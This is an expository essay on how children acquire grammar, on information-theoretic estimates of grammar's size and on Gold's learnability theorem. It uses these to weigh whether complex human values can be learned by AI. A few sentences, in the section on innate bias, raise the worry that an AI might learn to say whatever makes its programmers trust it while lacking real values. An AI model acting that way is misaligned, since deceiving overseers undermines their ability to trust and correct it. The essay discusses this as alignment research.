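# Children's Acquisition of Grammar as Evidence That Complex Targets Are Learned Reliably

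## The argument from grammar and its premises

Language acquisition is the process by which children come to understand and speak the language of the people around them. Much of what they acquire is a grammar, the system in a speaker's mind that determines which sentences belong to the language and what structure they have. Parents do not teach it, and mostly could not, because speakers follow rules that linguists are still trying to write down. Yet most children have the core of it by about age five. How they acquire it has been a central dispute in linguistics and cognitive science since the 1960s, when Noam Chomsky argued that experience alone could not explain it.

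The same facts have since come up in a debate about artificial intelligence. Some researchers expect an advanced AI's goals to differ from human values, partly because those values are so complicated. But grammar is also complicated, and each generation of children learns it correctly from patchy evidence. If children can reliably learn something that complicated, perhaps a machine can learn human values.

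### The small-target argument

The pessimistic case starts from the orthogonality thesis, the claim that a highly intelligent system could pursue almost any goal, including a pointless one such as making paperclips. The thesis leaves open how much work it would take to give a system a good goal, which is the subject of "complexity of value". Eliezer Yudkowsky gives the standard definition in *Complexity of value*. An AI written to do the right things "without further looking at humans" would need preferences that contain a large amount of data. The amount is measured by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces the data.

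Yudkowsky imagines somebody asking an AI for "worthwhile happiness". The AI proposes a universe full of tiny learning programs that receive high rewards. After some explanation it proposes a human brain with a wire in its pleasure center, and after more explanation a person living in a simulation. Each correction adds a fact that did not follow from the earlier ones, and the series goes on for a long time. Yudkowsky also thinks value is fragile. An AI with 950 bytes of a 1,000-byte definition of value might produce none of the value, rather than 95% of it, if the missing bytes held the requirement that somebody be conscious to enjoy the result. Katja Grace restates this traditional case in *But exactly how complex and fragile*, a post about her own doubts. In her restatement, the future we want is hard to write down, and most futures that fit a slightly wrong description would be worthless.

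A definition of 1,000 bytes is 8,000 bits long, and there are 2 to the power of 8,000 strings of that length. According to the small-target argument, an AI's goals are therefore unlikely to land on a string that would do, even if a great many would. But this arithmetic gives the odds only for a goal drawn at random, and developers don't draw goals at random. *Against Muddling Through*, a series of essays from the pessimistic side, lists "Good is a smaller target than smart" and "Goodness is harder" as separate claims. They need separate support because the difficulty of hitting a target depends on its size and also on what information the aiming process gets and how it uses that information.

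The standard definition allows for this, since it concerns an AI that gets no further data from humans. Yudkowsky himself concludes that nobody can write complex values in by hand, so the machine will have to learn them. The worry then becomes that the training examples may never cover some of the distinctions that matter. That would leave a few dozen of the thousand bytes ambiguous, which could be enough to ruin the result if the target is fragile.

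### The argument in six steps

Grammar is a case where learners seem to get past exactly that kind of ambiguity. The argument runs:

1. A grammar is a complex target.
2. Children get limited, noisy and mostly positive evidence about it.
3. They converge on it reliably all the same.
4. So complexity alone does not make a target hard to hit.
5. Human values resemble grammar in the relevant respects.
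6. So the complexity of human values does not, by itself, make them hard to pass on to an AI.

Convergence means that different learners of one language end up with the same grammar, or with grammars that agree on nearly all sentences. Step 4 follows from the first three premises, because a single complex target that learners reach nearly every time refutes the rule that learners miss complex targets. Step 6 is a modest claim, since values might be hard to pass on for some other reason. For example, a machine could learn well what people value without adopting those values.

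The case also appeals to anyone who hopes to build a learner. In *Innateness and Language*, a Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, Gabe Dupre points out that children in Leeds say "cat" and children in Ljubljana say "mačka", a difference that only experience can explain. So the genes do not contain finished English or Slovene. They build a learner, and the speech around the child supplies the rest. Complexity of value, as Yudkowsky defines it, rules out a simple direct statement of the right goals but still allows for a fairly simple learner that picks up complicated goals from data.

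The argument depends most on premise 5. The closest source for it is *Learning Normativity*, a research agenda on teaching norms to machines that uses language learning as its main example. People make mistakes when they speak, so children have to work out which of the speech they hear is correct. Any given teacher, dictionary or example may be wrong. Adults can usually tell a good sentence from a bad one, but the rules they can state never cover every case. *Learning Normativity* compares linguists to philosophers trying to define a concept that everybody already uses. Yet with language, "basically everyone learns it successfully". *Learning Normativity* does not infer from this that alignment will be easy. It treats whether getting 99% of the way would be safe enough as a separate question, and it calls inner alignment, roughly the problem of whether a trained system really adopts the objective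 its trainers chose, perhaps the more pressing issue.

Others skip grammar and compare AI training with the way people acquire values. *Evolution is a bad analogy for AGI* argues that human learning within a lifetime is the closest comparison we have for how an AI will acquire its values. A presidential column from the Association for Psychological Science describes raising children as the alignment problem that humans have always faced, but adds that children can change and even reject their parents' values, which people usually don't want from an AI.

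### Positive evidence and the question rule

Positive evidence consists of example sentences from the language. Negative evidence is information that a given string of words does not belong to it. In Yudkowsky's story about happiness, the AI gets a lot of negative evidence, since somebody rejects each bad proposal. Small children get much less. Dąbrowska (2015), in *What exactly is Universal Grammar, and has anyone seen it?*, grants that parents do not reliably correct errors, but notes that they ask for clarification and rephrase what the child has said, and that children respond to these hints. Yang, Bisazza and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument*, also distinguish direct evidence, meaning examples of the construction the child is learning, from indirect evidence, meaning examples of related constructions that bear on it.

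English yes/no questions are the standard example. A child hears "The boy will win" and "Will the boy win?" and has to work out how the two relate. One rule that fits is to move the first auxiliary verb (a word such as "will", "can" or "is") to the front. Another is to move the auxiliary of the main clause. Both rules produce the same question when a sentence has only one auxiliary, so the child could hear thousands of such sentences without learning which rule adults follow. The rules produce different results when the subject contains its own auxiliary, as in "The boy who can swim will win". Dupre discusses a third candidate, which lets any auxiliary move.

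| Rule | From "The boy will win" | From "The boy who can swim will win" |
|---|---|---|
| Move the first auxiliary | Will the boy win? | Can the boy who swim will win? |
| Move the main-clause auxiliary | Will the boy win? | Will the boy who can swim win? |
| Move any auxiliary | Will the boy win? | Either of the two |

English speakers turn "The boy who can swim will win" into "Will the boy who can swim win?" and reject "Can the boy who swim will win?". The rule they follow is structural, meaning that it depends on how the words group together. No rule that counts words from the start of the sentence could replace it, because a subject can be any length and contain any number of auxiliaries. Moving the first auxiliary to the front looks like a simpler rule, since it requires little more than a sense of word order, and Chomsky argued that a learner without special guidance ought to try it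 first. Children do not seem to settle on it, however. Yang and colleagues cite 1987 experiments by Crain and Nakayama in which children from about four years and seven months consistently applied the structural rule.

The table also shows the limits of positive evidence. One clear example of "Will the boy who can swim win?" refutes the first-auxiliary rule but not the any-auxiliary rule, which also allows the sentence. Lasnik and Lidz (2016), in an objection that Dupre reports, use this point against people who think a few well-chosen examples would show which rule is right. They argue that the child must learn that the main auxiliary *has* to move, and a list of good sentences doesn't show that anything is forbidden.

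A learner that works with probabilities can get around this. Suppose the any-auxiliary rule would produce the two forms equally often. The probability that ten such questions in a row would all have the main auxiliary in front would then be 1 in 1,024, whereas under the structural rule it would be certain. The absence of the bad form therefore becomes evidence against the any-auxiliary rule. This works only if the child hears such questions and notices which form they take.

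### The poverty-of-the-stimulus argument

Chomsky drew a conclusion from cases like this one, and linguists call the reasoning the argument from the poverty of the stimulus. Dąbrowska sets it out in four steps, which go roughly like this:

1. Children know certain things about their language.
2. To learn them from what they hear, they would need data of a particular kind.
3. What they hear contains no such data, or too little to guarantee learning.
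4. So the knowledge is innate.

In the case of the question rule, children know that "Can the boy who swim will win?" is wrong, and the data that would teach them this would be questions with an auxiliary inside the subject. *Poverty of the Stimulus Without Tears* (Pearl, 2021) treats this as an ordinary induction problem, in which the data fit several hypotheses and the child still reliably picks the right one. In the language of learning theory, the child has a hypothesis class, which is the set of grammars it might conclude it is learning, and an inductive bias, which makes it prefer one hypothesis over another that fits the data equally well. In these terms, the argument is that the child's inductive bias leads it to the right grammar, since the data alone can't settle the choice.

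Pullum and Scholz (2002), in *Empirical assessment of stimulus poverty arguments*, complain that defenders of the stimulus poverty argument usually mix together several claims about children. They list thirteen, including that children always succeed, that they end up with systems much like their neighbors', that they hear no negative evidence, and that what they do hear is full of errors. To support one instance of the argument properly, a linguist would have to describe exactly what the child knows, identify the sentences that could teach it, show that a learner relying on data could not learn it without those sentences, and show that the child learned it without ever hearing them.

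Pullum and Scholz give the deliberately silly example of the idiom "by and large". No other English phrase has its structure, so nobody could work out from the rest of the language that it is correct. Someone who had never heard it and still recognized it as good English would be a genuine case of the kind the argument needs. Pullum and Scholz examined four published cases, including the question rule, and found that none held up. They conclude that linguists had yet to do the work needed to support the innateness claim, not that the claim is false. They also set aside the lack of negative evidence as a separate problem, and think that people grossly overstate what Gold's 1967 theorem about learning from positive examples shows about it.

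Convergence, the claim that all speakers of a language end up with essentially the same grammar, gets even less scrutiny. Dąbrowska quotes three well-known statements of it and observes that all three are made without evidence. The argument from grammar takes its third premise from this literature, so it has the same gap in evidence.

### Innate bias or rich input

Nativists and empiricists offer competing explanations for whatever convergence there is. Nativists hold that children have innate knowledge specific to language, or innate limits on the grammars they will consider. Empiricists hold that the speech children hear is rich enough for them to learn grammar with general learning abilities. Both sides accept that something is innate. Dupre's example of an empiricist, the psychologist Michael Tomasello, credits children with innate systems for spotting patterns, reading other people's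 intentions and sharing attention, none of them specific to language. As Dupre points out, the four steps above therefore don't establish nativism on their own. They show at most that something innate guides the child, and nativists need the further premise that it is specific to language.

Linguists care most about that further premise. For AI, it matters less than how much of the child's success comes from the input and how much from the child. Developers can give a machine far more input than any child hears, but they cannot simply give it the child's bias, which evolution produced and nobody has fully described. A learner with the child's data and a different bias might settle on the first-auxiliary rule and get every simple question right. No one would notice the error until the learner had to form a question from a sentence whose subject contains its own auxiliary, such as "the boy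 who can swim".

Yudkowsky expects something similar with values. An AI that gives good answers to moral questions may have learned what is good, or it may have learned to say whatever makes its programmers trust it, and the training examples could fit both.

The poorer the evidence children learn from, the more their convergence on a grammar supports the claim that complexity is no obstacle to learning. But poor evidence also means that children relied mostly on their bias, so their success says little about a learner without it. If the evidence is richer, the feat is less remarkable, but the lesson carries over to machines more easily. This second version of the argument seems more useful for AI because developers can supply richer evidence.

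Language models offer a partial test because they start training with no language-specific knowledge or biases, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Innateness and (Large) Language Models* explains. Yang and colleagues found that such models can pick up some of the disputed rules from as little as 10 million words, though less efficiently than children as the input grows. Even if the models fully succeeded, the result would apply only to grammar. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* describes innate reward signals that direct human learners toward faces and voices and make social bonding and play rewarding in themselves. A child may not need most of these signals to learn where "will" goes in a question, but it is much less obvious that a child could learn to care about other people without them.

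## How much information a grammar contains

The argument's first premise is that a grammar is a complex target. In the small-target argument, complexity is measured in bits, so comparing grammar with human values requires a figure in bits for grammar too. Published figures for English syntax range from 134 to nearly 100,000 bits, and much of that spread comes from differences in how the grammar is encoded.

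### Description length and the choice of code

The description length of an object is the number of bits needed to describe it in a given coding language. *Building Probabilistic Models for Natural Language* gives the example of a 34-character fragment of a grammar, which takes 272 bits as ordinary computer text, at eight bits per character. In a code designed for grammars, the fragment's first three rules take 12, 12 and 15 bits.

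Hsu and Chater (2010) calculate how many bits are needed to encode a complete toy grammar. It has eight rules and four words, and it allows four sentences, including "Mary smiled at John". Their code uses 218 bits for this grammar. About 86 specify the rules, and the other 132 record how often each rule and symbol occurs, to two decimal places. Rounding the frequencies to one decimal place would shrink the grammar to about 153 bits, and it would still allow the same four sentences.

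Kolmogorov complexity, the shortest-program measure that Yudkowsky uses, depends on the programming language, but only to a limited extent. Hsu, Chater and Vitányi (2013), in *Language learning from positive evidence, reconsidered*, cite the invariance theorem, under which the shortest programs for the same object in any two languages that can express every possible computation differ in length by at most a fixed constant. The difference is limited because a programmer can always put a translator in front of the program, and the translator has the same length whatever the object is. The constant hardly matters for very long objects. But if the translator takes 10,000 bits, a grammar of 700 bits in one language could take 10,700 in the other. Hsu and colleagues therefore warn that the choice of language is crucial for learning in practice.

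Perfors, Tenenbaum and Regier (2011) took the sentences that adults spoke to one child, Adam, and replaced each word with its part of speech. After they dropped the ungrammatical and most complicated sentences, 2,336 sentence patterns remained. They then scored several grammars that cover all of the patterns, giving simpler grammars a higher prior probability, which converts directly into a code length. A plain list of the patterns takes about 97,500 bits, while two grammars that build sentences from nested phrases take about 1,190 and 2,260 bits. So a learner that could only memorize lists would have to learn a target at least forty times as long as a learner that already had the idea of a phrase.

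Hsu and colleagues suggest that people share a mental code, and that natural languages suit it because earlier speakers with the same kind of mind learned and produced them. A grammar that is long when written as a computer program could then be short in a child's mental code.

### Mollica and Piantadosi's estimate

Mollica and Piantadosi (2019), in *Humans store about 1.5 megabytes of information during language acquisition*, tried to avoid assuming any particular code for grammar. They estimated how uncertain a learner is about English before learning it and how uncertain an adult is afterwards, and counted the difference as the information learned. For example, someone who starts with eight equally likely options and learns which is right gains three bits. Their calculation is a back-of-the-envelope Fermi estimate, and they claim only to get the order of magnitude right.

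| What the speaker knows | Low estimate (bits) | Best guess (bits) | High estimate (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sounds | 375 | 750 | 1,500 |
| Word forms | 200,000 | 400,000 | 640,000 |
| Word meanings | 553,809 | 12,000,000 | 40,000,000 |
| Word frequencies | 40,000 | 80,000 | 120,000 |
| Syntax | 134 | 697 | 1,394 |
| Total | 794,318 | 12,481,447 | 40,762,894 |

For sounds, they looked at acoustic cues such as voice onset time, the delay that helps listeners tell "p" from "b". Before learning, the learner treats every perceptible delay as equally likely. Afterwards, the learner expects delays close to the typical one for each sound. For "b"-like sounds the gain is five bits, which shrinks the range of uncertainty to about a thirty-second of its original size. Rounding across several such cues, they assumed 50 sounds at 15 bits each.

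For word forms, they assumed that an adult knows 40,000 words and idioms and asked how hard each one is to predict, sound by sound. A predictor based only on how common each sound is needs 43 bits per word, and one that also uses the previous three sounds needs 16. The figure was still falling as the predictors improved, so they settled on 10 bits.

The information in word meanings is much harder to measure, because no theory of meaning is generally accepted. Mollica and Piantadosi treated each meaning as a small region in a space with hundreds of dimensions. They used WordNet, a database that links English words by meaning, to compare a word's distance from its near neighbors with its distance from remote ones. This suggested roughly one bit per dimension, or 12 million bits for 40,000 words with 300 dimensions each. For their low estimate, they assumed that the child is born with all 40,000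 concepts and only has to match them to words.

In an online test of word frequency, 251 people judged which of two words was more common. They were right 77% of the time, about what one would expect if people sorted words into four levels of frequency, which takes two bits per word.

The syntax figure comes from 111 example sentences in a linguistics textbook. Mollica and Piantadosi reasoned that anyone who knows English syntax can work out how the words in each sentence group together. If every grouping joins two parts, a three-word sentence has two possible structures, because the middle word can go with the first or the last. Choosing between them takes one bit. The number of possible structures, given by the Catalan numbers, grows quickly with sentence length. An 11-word sentence has 16,796, so identifying the right one takes about 14 bits. The total for all 111 sentences is 697 bits.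 For the low estimate, they halved the length of every sentence. For the high estimate, they assumed that linguists could find twice as many sentences with distinct structures.

The total of about 12.5 million bits would almost fit on a floppy disk. To learn that much in 18 years, a person must learn about 1,900 bits a day, or 121 on the low estimate. Syntax accounts for far less of the total, and a child who has mastered it by age five has learned an average of one bit of it every two or three days.

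### Is grammar a complex target?

The syntax figure of 697 bits matters most to the argument from grammar, and it rests on an unusual way of counting. It covers how speakers group the words of good sentences, but not their knowledge that "Can the boy who swim will win?" is a bad one. The count also assumes that every sentence divides into pairs of parts, so it includes nothing for learning that phrases nest. Whether children have to learn this is part of the dispute between nativists and empiricists. Perfors and colleagues argue that an ideal learner could infer it from a few hours of speech.

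The figure may also be too high. It treats the 111 sentences as having almost no structure in common, but a single rule about English noun phrases could determine the grouping in many of them.

Other methods of counting give quite different figures. English speakers can say "Which team do you wanna beat?" but not "Which team do you wanna win?". Hsu and Chater calculate that this one restriction adds 158 bits to a learner's grammar if the code keeps grammatical symbols separate from vocabulary, and 283 bits if it combines them. Even at the lower figure, five such restrictions would take more bits than Mollica and Piantadosi allow for all of syntax. Hsu, Chater and Vitányi (2010), in *The probabilistic analysis of language acquisition*, treat such figures as a way to compare constructions, because the absolute amounts depend on the code.

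Word meanings make up 96% of the total, and their estimate is the least precise. *How much information is in a language?*, an admiring but unconvinced blog post, objects that many meanings would not exist in anyone's head without language, so a child cannot simply match words to existing concepts. It also points out that the best guess counts the information needed to place each word along 300 dimensions, but not the information needed to know what those dimensions are. The arithmetic also seems to be wrong. Mollica and Piantadosi's formula for sounds counts one bit for halving the spread of a distribution, but their formula for meanings counts only half a bit. Correcting this would roughly double the 12 million bits.

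Most of the 12.5 million bits are vocabulary rather than grammar. Syntax accounts for somewhere between several hundred bits and a few thousand, and the higher figures come from the simplified speech that Perfors and colleagues studied. Yudkowsky's imaginary definition of value was 8,000 bits long, and nobody has measured the real one. A skeptic could fairly reply that 697 bits is 87 bytes, and that success with so small a target is little evidence about large ones.

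Vocabulary is a partial answer to the skeptic, since people apparently learn millions of bits of information about words. But a vocabulary is a long list of mostly separate facts, each with its own evidence, and someone who only vaguely knows what a concertina is can still speak good English. If value is as fragile as Yudkowsky fears, small gaps in a learner's grasp of it would matter much more.

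697 bits is enough to pick out one system from about 10^210, far too many for a learner to find the right one by luck. For comparison, the observable universe contains only about 10^80 atoms. Grammar may well be much simpler than human values, but it is still complex enough to test whether learners can reach a target that nobody could hit by chance.

### A blind draw and a learner

Suppose it takes *n* bits to specify a target. A process that sets each bit by tossing a coin hits the target with probability 2 to the power of minus *n*. If each example gives a learner *k* useful bits, each one cuts the remaining possibilities by a factor of 2 to the power of *k*, and the learner needs about *n*/*k* examples. At one bit per example, each example rules out half of the remaining possibilities.

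| Target | Bits | Chance of a blind hit | Examples at 1 bit each | Examples at 0.1 bit each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English syntax, best guess | 697 | 1 in 10^210 | 697 | 6,970 |
| Yudkowsky's imaginary definition of value | 8,000 | 1 in 10^2,408 | 8,000 | 80,000 |
| All knowledge of English, best guess | 12.5 million | 1 in 10^3,760,000 | 12.5 million | 125 million |

Making the target one bit longer halves the chance of guessing it at random, but a learner that gets one bit of information from each example needs only one more example.

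The verb "donate" shows how ordinary sentences can give a learner useful information about grammar. English speakers say "He donated some money to the charity" but not "He donated the charity some money", although "give" allows both orders. A learner who treats the two verbs alike might expect the order with "to" only 20% of the time, while a learner who knows the restriction always expects it with "donate". The restriction therefore makes each sentence like "He donated some money to the charity" five times as probable, which Hsu and Chater's method counts as about 2.3 bits in its favor. Direct teaching can provide more information. Mollica and Piantadosi calculate that telling a child which of 40,000 known concepts a word stands for supplies about 15 bits.

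The restriction on "wanna" saves less, about 0.4 bits per relevant sentence. By the lower estimate, encoding the restriction takes 158 bits, and a learner needs 386 such sentences to offset that. By the higher estimate, the learner needs 691. Based on their frequency in the spoken part of the British National Corpus, a large collection of British English, a child would hear about 1.2 such sentences a year. At that rate, learning the restriction would take more than 300 years, so the number of examples a learner needs has to be considered together with how often they occur. Hsu and Chater mention several other ways children might learn it. The restriction might follow from a more general rule with plenty of other evidence, or children might use information beyond the sentences themselves, including innate knowledge.

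The ratio *n*/*k* also leaves out the work of finding the right hypothesis. A learner that checked 10 to the power of 210 systems one at a time would never finish, however good its evidence. Formal bounds on sample size also add a margin that depends on how reliable the learner has to be. Still, complexity matters in a similar way for an idealized learner that prefers the simplest explanation of its data. Hsu and colleagues describe a 1978 theorem by Ray Solomonoff showing that this learner's total expected prediction error, over an endless stream of data, stays below a fixed multiple of the target's Kolmogorov complexity. Doubling the target's complexity therefore doubles the limit on the error. No computer can run this learner exactly, so real learners can only approximate it.

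### Which description matters

Developers don't draw goals at random, so the small-target argument needs a description of the goal that fits the process that sets it. For a learner, the relevant measure is the goal's length in the learner's own code, because a hypothesis's code length corresponds to its prior probability, as Hsu and Chater note. A hypothesis that takes ten fewer bits to state than another starts out about a thousand times as likely.

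A learner's code can also change with experience. A program that defined "cruel" from scratch would be enormous. An AI that has read a great deal of human writing may already have the concept, and could then pick it out with a few bits. Human values could be complex by the standard definition and still take few bits to specify to that AI.

Yudkowsky's worry about training examples that fit more than one goal still applies. A code with a short name for what people value probably also has short names for similar concepts, such as what earns their approval. Picking the right concept out of a thousand similar ones takes only about ten bits, but those bits have to come from examples that fit some of the concepts and not others. Adding more examples that fit all of them would not help.

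## Gold's theorem on learning from positive examples

In 1967 the computer scientist E. Mark Gold proved that a learner sometimes cannot identify a language from positive examples alone, however many it gets. The difficulty comes from how the candidate languages fit inside one another, regardless of how complicated each one is. Linguists and psychologists have often treated the theorem as proof that children are born knowing something about grammar, but it does not prove this.

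### The model

In Gold's model, a language is a set of strings, which are finite sequences of symbols from a fixed alphabet. For English, the symbols could be words and the strings sentences. The learner receives a *text*, an infinite sequence of sentences from one language. The sentences can come in any order and can repeat, but every sentence of the language must appear at least once.

After each sentence, the learner names the language it thinks it is hearing. Johnson (2004), in *Gold's Theorem and Cognitive Science*, represents the learner as a function *f* from the sentences so far to a guess:

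*f*(*s*₁, *s*₂, …, *s*ₙ) = the guess after *n* sentences

The learner identifies the language in the limit if, after some finite point, its guess is correct and never changes. The learner gets no feedback on whether its guesses are correct, and it doesn't have to detect when it has succeeded. A class of languages is learnable if a single learner can identify every language in the class from every possible text.

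Under this standard, the learner may need a billion sentences or a billion years, but it must end with exactly the right set of sentences, even if somebody has arranged the text to mislead it.

### Why no learner can succeed

Gold's theorem, in the general form that Johnson gives it, is that no learner can learn a class of languages that contains both an endless chain of languages, each larger than and including the one before, and the union of that chain. For example, suppose L1 contains "It is cold" and "It is very cold", L2 adds "It is very very cold", L3 allows up to three uses of "very", and so on. The union, L∞, contains every sentence in these languages and nothing else, so it allows any number of uses of "very". No learner can learn a class that contains L∞ and all the languages in the chain.

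To see why, suppose that some learner could. An adversary who knows how the learner works can build a text that defeats it:

1. The adversary presents the sentences of L1, over and over, until the learner guesses L1. The learner must do so eventually, because repeating those sentences forever would be a proper text for L1.
2. The adversary then adds the new sentence from L2. Everything the learner has heard so far also belongs to L2, so this could still be a text for L2, and the learner must eventually guess L2.
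3. The adversary goes on in the same way to L3, L4 and every later language in the chain.

The finished text contains every sentence of L∞ and no others, so L∞ is the language the learner should have identified. But the learner has changed its guess infinitely many times, so it has not identified L∞. If the learner instead guesses L∞ early and sticks to it, the adversary keeps presenting sentences from whichever small language it had reached, and the learner is wrong forever.

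Every strategy fails in one of these two ways, which Scholz (2004), in *Gold's theorems and the logical problem of language acquisition*, illustrates with two imaginary learners. Bold Bonnie will guess an infinite language while a finite one still fits the sentences she has heard. If the finite one is the target, no later sentence can show her the mistake. Cautious Connie never guesses an infinite language while a finite one fits. Since a finite one always does, she never reaches L∞.

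The languages in the chain don't have to be finite. Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024), in *Language Generation in the Limit*, a paper mainly about the easier task of producing new correct sentences, prove the theorem with arithmetic progressions. These are sets of evenly spaced integers that run either upward from a starting point or in both directions. Each progression counts as a language and each integer as a sentence. The adversary needs only the progressions with a spacing of one:

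| Stage | What the adversary shows | The stage ends when the learner guesses |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0, 1, 2 and upward | All integers from 0 up |
| 1 | −1, then upward from where stage 0 stopped | All integers from −1 up |
| 2 | −2, then upward from where stage 1 stopped | All integers from −2 up |
| 3 | −3, then upward from where stage 2 stopped | All integers from −3 up |

Each stage has to end. Otherwise the adversary could keep counting upward and produce a complete text for the language in the last column. Over all the stages, the adversary shows every integer, so the right answer is the set of all integers, and the learner has given a wrong answer infinitely often.

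### What negative evidence changes

Gold also considered a learner with an *informant*, a source that eventually presents every possible string and labels it as belonging to the language or not. Clark and Lappin (2010), in *Computational Learning Theory and Language Acquisition*, describe the simple learner he used, which lists the candidate languages in any order and always guesses the first one consistent with all the labels so far. Every wrong language ahead of the target differs from it on at least one string, and the informant eventually presents that string. The learner therefore reaches the target after a finite number of errors and stays there.

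In one of Clark and Lappin's examples, the target language consists of some number of *a*'s followed by the same number of *b*'s, as in "aabb". A larger candidate language allows the two numbers to differ. Every sentence of the target also belongs to the larger language, so no positive example could rule the larger one out. A learner can rule it out if told that "aab" is not in the target language.

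Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) state in *Contrastive Identification and Generation in the Limit* that, with an informant, some learner can succeed on any class of languages that can be put in a numbered list. According to Gold's abstract, reprinted in the Language Evolution and Computation Bibliography, an informant is enough for learning the context-sensitive languages, but a text is not enough even for the regular languages. The context-sensitive languages are a very large class that seems to include every human language, while the regular languages are those that a machine with a fixed amount of memory can recognize.

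No child has an informant of this kind, and children cannot make up for the lack by treating everything they haven't heard as ungrammatical. Scholz gives the example of a learner who has never heard "wombat" and "soliloquy" in the same clause and concludes that grammar forbids it. Any finite sample of speech has countless such gaps, most of which have nothing to do with grammar.

The list-searching learner can be impractically slow when the target is complicated, because a language that takes *n* bits to describe may have around 2 to the power of *n* others ahead of it in the list. The learner still succeeds by Gold's standard, which does not depend on speed.

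### Tell-tale sets

In 1980 Dana Angluin worked out exactly which classes of languages are learnable from positive examples. Every language L in the class must have a *tell-tale*, a finite set of its sentences that no smaller candidate inside L contains in full. Once a learner has heard the whole tell-tale, it can guess L without running Bonnie's risk, because every smaller candidate inside L lacks a sentence the learner has heard.

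*A Characterization of List Language Identification in the Limit* (Charikar, Pabbaraju and Tewari, 2025) gives two classes of languages over the integers that show how the condition works. In the first, each language consists of all the integers except one. None of these languages lies inside another, so they all meet Angluin's condition trivially. A learner can check the integers in the order 0, −1, 1, −2, 2 and so on, and guess that the missing one is the first it hasn't yet seen. Eventually it will have seen every integer that comes before the missing one in this order, and its guess will stop changing.

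Adding one very simple language, the set of all integers, makes the class unlearnable. This language would need a tell-tale too, but any finite set leaves out some integer, say 17. The language "all integers except 17" then contains that finite set and is smaller than the set of all integers, so the finite set can't be a tell-tale.

A small amount of noise also makes the learnable version unlearnable. Li and colleagues point out that if a text may contain a single wrong example, the complete list of integers becomes a possible text for every language in the class. The learner could then see the same data whichever integer the language excludes. Children hear more than one mistake, so they must discount errors in some way that Gold's model leaves out.

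The fact that one language contains another does not by itself prevent learning. A learner choosing only between the main-clause rule for English questions and the looser any-auxiliary rule can start with the stricter one and switch if it ever hears "Can the boy who swim will win?". Clark and Lappin explain that this strategy works for any finite class, as long as the learner tries smaller languages before the larger ones that contain them. It fails when the class consists of an infinite chain of ever-larger languages and their union, because the learner never runs out of smaller languages to try before the union.

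### Complexity plays no part in the theorem

Gold's proof uses only how the languages in a class relate to one another, and it places no conditions on the internal structure of any language. Johnson lists several well-known authors who instead describe the result as a theorem about complicated languages. The anthropologist Terrence Deacon, for example, wrote that Gold had proved that nobody could discover rules as complex as those of a natural language without explicit correction. The psychologist Jeffrey Elman and his co-authors suggested that relative clauses might make a language unlearnable in Gold's sense.

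Asking whether one particular language is learnable makes no sense in Gold's terms, because if the class contains only that language, a learner that always guesses it will be right from the start. Johnson also notes that an infinite class is trivial to learn if its languages have no sentences in common, since the learner can identify the language from the first sentence.

| Class of languages | Information needed to specify one of them | Learnable from positive examples? |
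|---|---|---|
| A single language | Any amount | Yes, by always guessing it |
| Languages with no sentences in common | Any amount | Yes, from the first sentence |
| All finite languages | A list of any length | Yes, by guessing exactly the sentences heard so far |
| All integers except one | One integer | Yes |
| All integers except one, plus the set of all integers | At most one integer | No |
| All integers from some point up, plus the set of all integers | At most one integer | No |

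This is the most useful part of Gold's work for the argument from grammar. It gives mathematical support to step 4, the claim that complexity alone does not make a target hard to hit, and that support doesn't depend on any facts about children. A learner could identify an 8,000-bit definition of value after one example if no rival definition allowed that example, yet it might never work out whether a single integer is missing from a list.

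The support is limited, because Gold's learners have unlimited time and computing power. The theorem concerns what they can eventually learn and doesn't show how many examples a complicated target would take. It is still useful because it shows that the difficulty lies in examples that fit more than one target. Yudkowsky's worry about an AI that learns to please its programmers would remain even if goodness took only a few bytes to define, as long as the examples fitted both goals.

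### From the theorem to innate grammar

Nativists have used the theorem as evidence for innate knowledge of grammar. Johnson reconstructs their argument in five steps:

1. If there are no constraints on language acquisition, then either children have negative evidence or natural languages are unlearnable.
2. If there are such constraints, they must be innate.
3. Children have no negative evidence.
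4. Natural languages are learnable.
5. So there are innate constraints on language acquisition.

Step 1 draws on the theorem, which shows that no learner can learn every possible set of strings, because those sets include chains like the "very" languages. Children only have to learn human languages, and nobody speaks a language that consists only of "It is cold" and "It is very cold". According to Scholz, one of Gold's crucial assumptions is that the class of natural languages is *superfinite*, meaning that it contains every finite language and at least one infinite one. Clark and Lappin see no reason to believe this.

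A language is *substitutable* if any two phrases that can replace each other in one sentence can replace each other in every sentence. A simple program can learn any substitutable language from a reasonable number of positive examples, and some of these languages have relative clauses and yes/no questions. English is not substitutable, because "She eats", "She sleeps" and "She eats apples" are all fine but "She sleeps apples" is not. The substitutable languages show that a learnable class can contain rich grammars, but they don't identify the class that children learn.

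A limit on the class of possible languages is the sort of constraint nativists argue for, but step 2 also requires the constraint to be innate, and nativists want it to be specific to language as well. Johnson points out that nothing in Gold's model represents innateness, so the theorem cannot show where a constraint comes from. Clark and Lappin add that a learner doesn't need a built-in description of the languages it can learn. A learner that only memorizes what it hears can learn every finite language and no infinite one. This restriction comes from how its memory works, not from a rule about which languages are possible.

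Most empiricist replies have disputed step 3. *Space-Efficient Language Generation in the Limit* (2026) describes the claim that infants learn grammar from positive examples alone as "now-contentious". The philosophers Jesse Prinz and Fiona Cowie argue that children have indirect negative evidence, because a child who keeps expecting a certain kind of sentence and never hears one can conclude that such sentences are ungrammatical. Cowie also thinks that general-purpose preferences among hypotheses might be enough.

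Johnson replies that neither suggestion gets around the theorem. It applies to every function from sentences to guesses, including learners that treat silence as evidence, prefer simple rules or forget most of what they hear. No inductive bias lets a learner learn every language in the chain from every text. Adding meaning, tone of voice or social context doesn't automatically help, since Gold's "sentences" can include that information and the proof still works.

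Indirect negative evidence fails in Gold's setting because the adversary can withhold a grammatical sentence for an arbitrarily long time. Clark and Lappin explain that if sentences came at random with stable frequencies, a sentence's long absence would be evidence that it is ungrammatical. So Prinz and Cowie seem to be right about children, although they are wrong about the theorem.

The biggest problem is that steps 1 and 4 use "learnable" in different senses. Gold means identification in the limit. People who observe that children learn their languages mean something closer to what Johnson calls *acquirable*. A language is acquirable if almost any normal child, in almost any normal setting, picks up that language or something sufficiently similar between the ages of about one and five. Neither sense implies the other. Identifying a language from a class that is identifiable in the limit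 can take longer than a childhood, and children can reliably acquire languages from a class that is not identifiable in the limit because every learner would fail on some bizarre text.

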